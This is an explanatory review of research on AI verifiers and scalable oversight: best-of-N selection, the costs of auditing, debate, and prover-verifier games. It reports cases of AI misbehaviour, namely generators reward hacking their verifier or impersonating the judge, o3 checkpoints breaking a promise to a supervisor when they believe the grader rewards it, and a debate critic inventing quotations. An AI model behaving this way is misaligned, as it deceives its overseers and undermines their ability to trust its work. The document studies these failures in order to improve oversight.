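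Agrawal and colleagues didn't compare verification with a vote over more samples using the same amount of compute. That probably matters little here, since the fourth sample had added only 0.6 to 1.4 points. More seriously, they didn't measure how many of the problems gpt-oss-120b could solve itself. If it could solve nearly all of them, the experiment mainly shows that access to a stronger model helps, and the strongest generator has no stronger model to check it. Jain's small study also suggested that a verifier has to be at least as capable as the generator, but neither study tested models trained to verify. Wu and Raghunathan's trained 4B verifier helped an 8B generator, so a verifier doesn't always need to match the generator's overall ability.

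### Choosing the best of many solutions

Some verifiers give scores instead of verdicts, so a program can sample $N$ solutions and keep the one with the highest score. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* gives a short proof of the rule mentioned earlier, that scores with correlation $\rho$ to quality bring $\rho$ times a perfect verifier's gain. Measure quality $q$ and score $s$ on scales with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and assume that together they follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Then

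$$q = \rho s + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,e,$$

where $e$ is noise that is independent of the scores. Picking the highest score says nothing about $e$, which therefore averages zero in the chosen solution. That leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[q_{\text{chosen}}] = \rho\,\mathbb{E}[\max(s_1, \dots, s_N)].$$

The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If answer quality follows a bell curve, using a perfect verifier to pick the best of 100 answers would therefore raise quality by about 2.5 standard deviations. A verifier whose scores have a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$ with quality would raise it by about 1.25. Matching the perfect verifier's gain with the weaker one would take roughly two million samples instead of 100.

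The Gaussian assumption implies that scores are as informative at the top of the range as in the middle. This is false if the verifier gives top scores to some bad solutions. Suppose one solution in 100 is worthless but gets the highest possible score. The verifier will pick such a solution whenever the group contains one, which happens 5% of the time in a group of five and 63% of the time in a group of 100.

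A single correlation is a poor guide to how well a verifier will perform when only the top-scoring candidate is selected. In an artificial programming task, a verifier with a correlation of about 0.50 achieved only 32% of a perfect verifier's result with 4,096 samples. Correlation can also understate performance. A language model judging real Python programs had a correlation of only about 0.12, but its choices from 32 programs were about 74% as good as perfect ones. The 74% figure overstates the judge's skill, however, because even a random choice would score well above zero.

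Training can do more damage than selection because the generator learns to produce whatever scores well. In one test, a small model was trained for 400 steps to write programs that a simple, fixed verifier would score highly. The verifier's scores rose from 0.44 to 0.62. The score from running the programs rose to 0.62, then fell to 0.06 as the model settled on very short, useless outputs. When the team updated the verifier every 25 steps with test results for 10% of the programs, the final score from running them was 0.40, close to the 0.46 reached when test results were the reward. Each method was run only once. Even the run rewarded by real tests ended well below its peak of 0.69, so the verifier may not explain the whole decline.

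### How to divide the compute

A developer can spend compute on training the generator, training the verifier, or running more rounds on each problem. Let $C_G$ and $C_V$ be the two training costs, $W$ the number of problems, $R$ the number of rounds per problem, and $g$ and $v$ the costs of writing and checking one solution. The total is then

$$C = C_G + C_V + W\,[\,g + R\,(g + v)\,].$$

The developer pays for training once but pays for each round of writing and checking a solution on every problem. Suppose that training a verifier costs as much as writing a million solutions, and that checking a solution costs as much as writing one. If the trained verifier reaches the same accuracy in four fewer rounds, it saves the cost of eight solutions per problem, and the savings cover the cost of training after 125,000 problems.

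Researchers have measured several parts of this trade-off separately:

- **Solutions against checks.** In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang varied both the number of solutions and the number of repeated checks. A separate study by other researchers, *When To Solve, When To Verify*, found that verification needed far more compute than voting.
- **A larger generator against a verifier.** In a case study by Zhou and colleagues, a weak generator with a strong verifier matched a strong generator working alone and used fewer tokens. Tokens from models of different sizes don't cost the same, though, so fewer tokens needn't mean less compute.
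- **Training to solve against training to verify.** Small models trained for 1,000 steps on either task solved about equally many problems, as Chen and colleagues found.

None of these studies varied all three kinds of spending under one fixed budget, so they don't show how to divide it. The best split probably also changes as the generator improves, because its remaining mistakes become harder to catch but also rarer. Whether to spend more or less on the verifier then depends on how much harm an undetected mistake would do.

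### Facts leave less to check

In mathematics, a verifier can find an error in the text by checking whether each step follows from the ones before it. But a false factual claim may look exactly like a true one. If a model states the wrong final score for a basketball game, the verifier has to know the score or look it up to catch the mistake.

Lu and colleagues found larger gains from checking on mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than on questions about science, social science and common sense. Similarly, Song and colleagues found tiny gaps on trivia. Matrix multiplication can be checked with a shortcut, multiplying both sides by a random vector and comparing the results, although Lu and colleagues describe it as having none. Whether a task is easy to check therefore depends partly on whether the verifier knows such a method.

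Models can recognise some facts they can't reliably recall. In tests by Davidson and colleagues, GPT-5.4 gave the correct final score for only about half of NBA basketball games from around 2013. When shown a score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. Suppose two people propose different scores for a game and one is right. If the model's two verdicts are independent, it will accept only the correct score 70% of the time, only the wrong one 2% of the time, both 10% of the time and neither 18% of the time.

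More reasoning didn't meaningfully improve overall accuracy at checking these facts, although it had helped a lot with olympiad proofs. A model can find a faulty step by thinking longer, but it can't recall a fact it never learned. Extra reasoning made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements.

Using a second model family also offers less protection here than it might seem. On questions about past stock-market prices, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were each right over 90% of the time, but they failed on the same questions more than twice as often as expected by chance.

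Facts also change. On questions about the weekly US music chart, models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random top-ten song. A factual claim is therefore easiest to check when it includes a date and a reliable record exists. Looking up that record is a form of environment feedback and is likely to help more than another model judgment.

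### Writing and research

Davidson and colleagues call the remaining class of tasks aesthetic. People can recognise great prose without being able to write it or explain what makes it great, but they have no objective way to measure its quality. Real tasks usually mix this kind of judgment with parts that a verifier can check.

| Task | Checkable errors | What still takes judgment |
|---|---|---|
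| Mathematical proof | A step that doesn't follow, a missing case | Whether the theorem is interesting |
| Factual answer | A conflict with a dated record | Which facts are relevant |
| Research report | A number that doesn't match the data, a source that doesn't support the claim, code that doesn't run | Whether the question was worth asking, which finding matters most |
| Story or essay | A broken instruction, a contradiction in the text | Whether it is any good |

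A verifier trained only on the middle column could push a generator towards reports that are free of errors but useless. One trained on a judge's overall preference would also cover the last column, but it would learn the judge's taste. The whole-chain reward that Kim and colleagues used is a compromise, because it ties the judge's opinion to a specific weakness.

Evidence from real work suggests that current models are not yet good judges of less checkable tasks. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and holds them to the standards it expects of people. In October 2026, the leading models scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer or competing models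 met the standard for Epoch's employees. The models also preferred their own output to better human work.

That preference is more worrying for verification than the low scores are. A weak generator can still improve if the verifier recognises better work. But if the verifier prefers the generator's draft to a better human version, it will accept the draft too early, and training on its preferences would move the generator away from the better version. Davidson and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models can prefer a stronger model's output to their own, so the bias may not apply to every comparison. Researchers could measure the bias by hiding who wrote each piece and comparing the verifier's choices with those of experts, but this would again require people to judge the work.

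## Can people rely on a verifier that no person has graded?

Most of the studies so far measured whether a verifier raises scores on problems with known answers. But people who have to act on a solution they can't check need a good reason to believe it, and a verifier can raise scores without giving them one.

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 solutions, of which 100 are wrong, and the verifier rejects 60 of the wrong ones and accepts everything else. The share of correct solutions rises from 90% to 95.7%, but 40 of the accepted solutions are still wrong. Going by the verifier's verdicts, the error rate is zero instead of 4.3%, and running the verifier again won't reveal the errors if they come from a misconception that the two models share. A researcher with an answer key can count the 40 errors, but that count helps a user with a new problem and no answer key only if the models make similar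 mistakes on similar problems.

The surviving errors may not be accidents, either, since a generator can learn to exploit its verifier.

### Models that follow their grader

A model that pursues what its developers intend and one that pursues its grader's approval behave identically while the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to tell them apart. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and textbooks. In one copy's documents, graders reward a certain feature $f$ of computer code and the company's leaders prefer the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The measure is how much more often the model writes code with the feature when it believes the grader rewards it:

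$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where $G$ is the grader's preference and $D$ the developer's. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The team applied this to checkpoints (saved versions) from one training run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. On neutral questions of coding style, later checkpoints more often followed the grader over users and developers, while their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little.

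The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also reports a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then couldn't finish its task without that tool. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. The late checkpoint had also broken the promise close to 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, so its honesty seems to have depended largely on believing that honesty would be rewarded.

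In tests on short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which authority the models had been trained to please. But the o3 results come from a single run and apply only to the kinds of task tested. The team also can't rule out that something else in the documents favoured one side.

Reward-seeking can affect a learned verifier in two ways. When the verifier supplies the reward, a generator may learn to satisfy it instead of solving the problem. The verifier is also graded itself, for example against the answer key in self-trained verification. A reward-seeking verifier might notice the invalid cancellation in 16/64 and still accept the solution because the answer, 1/4, matches the key. Researchers couldn't tell from its good scores how it would behave on a problem with no key. This is an inference, because Højmark and colleagues didn't study verifiers. Researchers could test it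 by giving two copies of a verifier opposite beliefs about which verdicts earn a reward.

### Debate with a human judge

In some oversight methods, a person or a trusted model gives the verdict, and stronger AI systems only supply arguments. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers before a judge. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one. A judge who isn't sure whether cancelling the sixes is valid can still follow an opponent's counterexample, such as 12/24.

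Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

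The improvement is statistically significant, but the final accuracy is low. The percentages match 38 and then 53 correct judges out of 92, and 53 is too few to show that judges ended up doing better than guessing, which would give 50%. Judges' confidence helped somewhat in identifying correct judgments. Across the debate and group-discussion experiments, 61.3% of judgments after the debate were correct, compared with 74.0% of those made with a reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Results for AI judges were mixed. With no beliefs planted in advance, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

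Judges also respond to style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story with a known culprit. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or anchoring (giving undue weight to early information). Verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The study kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure probably overstates the effect of such tricks in general, although training debaters to win would also select the tricks that work.

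### Debate as a training signal

Debate can also supply the reward when a weak model judges a stronger one. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a weaker model judged whether a stronger model's answers to programming problems and visual puzzles were correct. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairs of models. In those three, the judge accepted 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points fewer wrong answers, and a single critique brought nearly all of the benefit.

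The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish this as a rule. Applying it to a new pair would also require problems with known answers, to test whether the critic is better than the judge.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, went further and trained the debaters. A Google DeepMind model acted as a generator, writing solutions to competition-style mathematics problems, and separately as a critic of those solutions. A weaker model, which stayed fixed during training, voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The generator's reward was the share $r$ of votes in favour of the solution, and the critic's was $1 - r$.

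Without a critic, the generator learned to fool the judge. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions included text impersonating the judge or a critic, and accuracy later fell while the reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed near its peak. Training on known answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on known answers. The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training before accuracy fell.

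Debate improved the training signal here, but a person reading a debate transcript would have to check every claim in it. In early experiments with no word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, so the team capped its criticism at 50 to 150 words. One prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but its reward came from winning, so it learned to find fault anyway. When the team weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations.

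### Solutions written to be checked

Prover-verifier games train a model to write solutions that a weaker model can check. Cem Anil and colleagues introduced them in 2021 for yes-or-no questions, and Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues extended them to mathematics in 2024. A strong prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a right answer is correct or, in a "sneaky" role, that a wrong one is. The verifier learns to tell right answers from wrong ones.

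*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines a checkable prover by two conditions, where $\pi(x)$ is the prover's solution to problem $x$ and $v$ is the verifier's score from 0 to 1.

- **Completeness:** if $\pi(x)$ has the correct answer, then $v(x, \pi(x)) = 1$.
- **Soundness:** if any text $z'$ gives a wrong answer, then $v(x, z') = 0$.

Training a model for both correctness and checkability can make it less accurate. In the 2024 work, the resulting model solved 60% of a set of grade-school problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee avoid this loss by having one model solve the problem and a translator rewrite the solution in a checkable form without changing its answer. In their tests, the solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions 56.9%, while their version of the ordinary game scored 22.3%.

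They also prove that at the game's equilibrium the translator is faithful and both conditions hold, but real training may not reach that equilibrium. Soundness covers every possible text, while the verifier trains only on the deceptions that the sneaky translator finds. Because "correct" refers to the final answer, a verifier that meets both conditions could still accept the invalid cancellation. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people find the translations easier to check. Even if they do, a clear translation might not show how the solver reached its answer.

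### Rejecting a solution for the right reason

A judge who rejects a bad solution for the wrong reason may accept the next bad one. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), presented at the AI conference AAAI, measured verdicts and reasons separately. Experts had marked long solutions as correct or flawed and, in most of the datasets, described the errors. Models then gave a verdict and named the flaw, and another model compared their explanation with the experts'. The verdict column gives an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect judge and falls when a model accepts flawed work or rejects correct work.

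| Material | Verdict, best model (F1) | Flaw correctly named, best model (%) | Flaw correctly named, human expert (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 0.94 | 80.4 | 34.4 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.80 | 69.1 | – |
| Questions applying theorems | 0.87 | 87.4 | – |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 0.97 | 76.8 | 59.6 |
| Such arguments with the right conclusion but faulty reasoning | – | 40.1 | 26.4 |

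The last row resembles the 16/64 problem, and both models and people did badly on it. People's low score suggests that the task is hard partly because people disagree about what counts as the flaw. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones would probably score higher.

The study also gives some direct support for teaching a verifier with reference solutions. When o3 could see the correct solution to a science problem, it named the same first error as the experts 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the best model without the solution. The margins of error overlap slightly.

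### Judges who know the model is usually right

In an earlier paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues tested people who knew that a model was right most of the time. In one study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, questioned GPT-3.5 about the problem, and answered again. The model's direct answers were right on three of the four questions. Participants' accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, below the 75% they would have scored by accepting all the model's direct answers.

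Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This didn't improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the model had got wrong. That comparison wasn't planned in advance, so it needs repeating.

The other study gave people far more time. In it, 106 freelancers each read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each answer online. Half of them also received the model's suggestions on what to check. Freelancers scored 73% with the suggestions and 74% without them, while GPT-4's answers were again 75% correct. Roughly 1,700 hours of research therefore produced no gain over believing the model every time. After their research, people were also more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

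These people weren't experts, and the models are old, but people judging a better model have even more reason to defer to it. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the 2022 experiments by Bowman and colleagues, in which people helped by a model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. They probably did better partly because they had knowledge the model lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

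### What a small audit can establish

People can also check an ungraded verifier by examining a random sample of the solutions it accepts. If a share $p$ of accepted solutions is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in $n$ checks is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest error rate that a clean audit leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If reviewers check 300 accepted solutions and find no errors, the upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 1%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks with no errors, and 0.01% takes about 30,000. If reviewers find one error in the 300 checks, the limit rises to about 1.6%. A 1% error rate would still mean 10,000 errors in a million accepted solutions.

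The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every error. If they miss half, the upper limit on the error rate after 300 clean checks doubles to 2%. An auditor can estimate how much reviewers miss by mixing in solutions with known flaws, and can hide the verifier's verdicts so that reviewers are less likely to defer to them. The sample also has to come from the problems on which people will use the system, and the audit has to be repeated if either model is retrained. A random audit can still miss rare kinds of failure altogether, just as random tests of a program can miss rare bugs.

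An audit of accepted solutions tests the generator and verifier together. If the generator makes mistakes in only 0.5% of its solutions, a verifier that accepts everything will probably look excellent. Measuring the verifier itself requires flawed solutions, but a random sample of 300 solutions from that generator would contain only one or two.

### How much harder better models are to audit

Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, argues that better models are harder to audit. The main results concern calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. A model that is 99% confident and right 95% of the time has a gap of four points. Suppose the model has error rate $\varepsilon$ and the auditor has $m$ labelled cases. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the smallest achievable error in estimating the gap is

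$$\left(\frac{L\varepsilon}{m}\right)^{1/3} \text{ with random cases,} \qquad \left(\frac{\varepsilon}{m}\right)^{1/2} \text{ with chosen cases,}$$

where $L$ limits how sharply the gap can change as confidence changes. "Chosen" means that the auditor decides which confidence levels to test next. Estimating the gap to within $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about $L/\varepsilon^2$ random labels or $1/\varepsilon$ chosen ones. With $L = 1$ and an error rate of 1%, that is 10,000 or 100.

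Just detecting a gap as large as the error rate takes about $1/\varepsilon$ labels. This matches the simpler audit, because a sample of that size contains one error on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. The cube-root formula assumes a continuous confidence score, so for a verifier that only accepts or rejects, the $3/n$ rule applies instead.

Wang also proves a limit on audits with no labels. A perfectly calibrated model and a badly calibrated one can give the same answers with the same confidence. Any method that uses only those outputs gives both models the same estimate, so it must be wrong about at least one. This holds however many outputs the method uses, and also when another model judges them.

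The proof is sound, but Wang's summary that self-evaluation provides "zero information" about calibration overstates the result. The theorem covers the worst case, in which the auditor knows nothing about how such models usually err. In Wang's own tests, confidence predicted which answers were right. Experience with similar models could make unlabelled evidence informative, though gaining that experience would have required labels.

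Wang also shows that the amount of auditing required can grow exponentially with the number of steps in a system, reaching 1,024 times the original amount after ten steps when $L = 2$. This result, too, is about calibration in the worst case. If reviewers check only final solutions, 300 checks that find no errors support the same 1% limit whether the loop ran for one round or twenty.

### Anchors or continuing judgment?

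One position is that people can rely on an ungraded verifier if they check it against evidence that its training couldn't influence. Random audits can limit its error rate, proof checkers can settle formal claims, and models from other families can catch some of the errors that similar models share. Auditors can also practise on models with known faults. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise in which four human teams investigated a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward and hide that it was doing so. Methods from the exercise later informed audits of production models.

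The opposing view is that oversight needs continuing human judgment. Yang and colleagues warn that models, task generators and evaluators may adapt to one another while performance by independent standards stagnates or declines. An old audit wouldn't reveal this, and a new one wouldn't either if the model could tell it was being audited and behave better. People also have to decide what counts as an error when the task changes.

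Anchoring seems workable where people can judge a solution but don't have time to judge them all. Several hundred careful reviews after each major update would be affordable for many uses, though people would still be judging solutions on a continuing basis. Anchoring works much less well where even careful reviewers can't tell whether a solution is right. If they judged with the help of debates and were right 57.6% of the time, as in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, about 127 of their 300 labels would be wrong.
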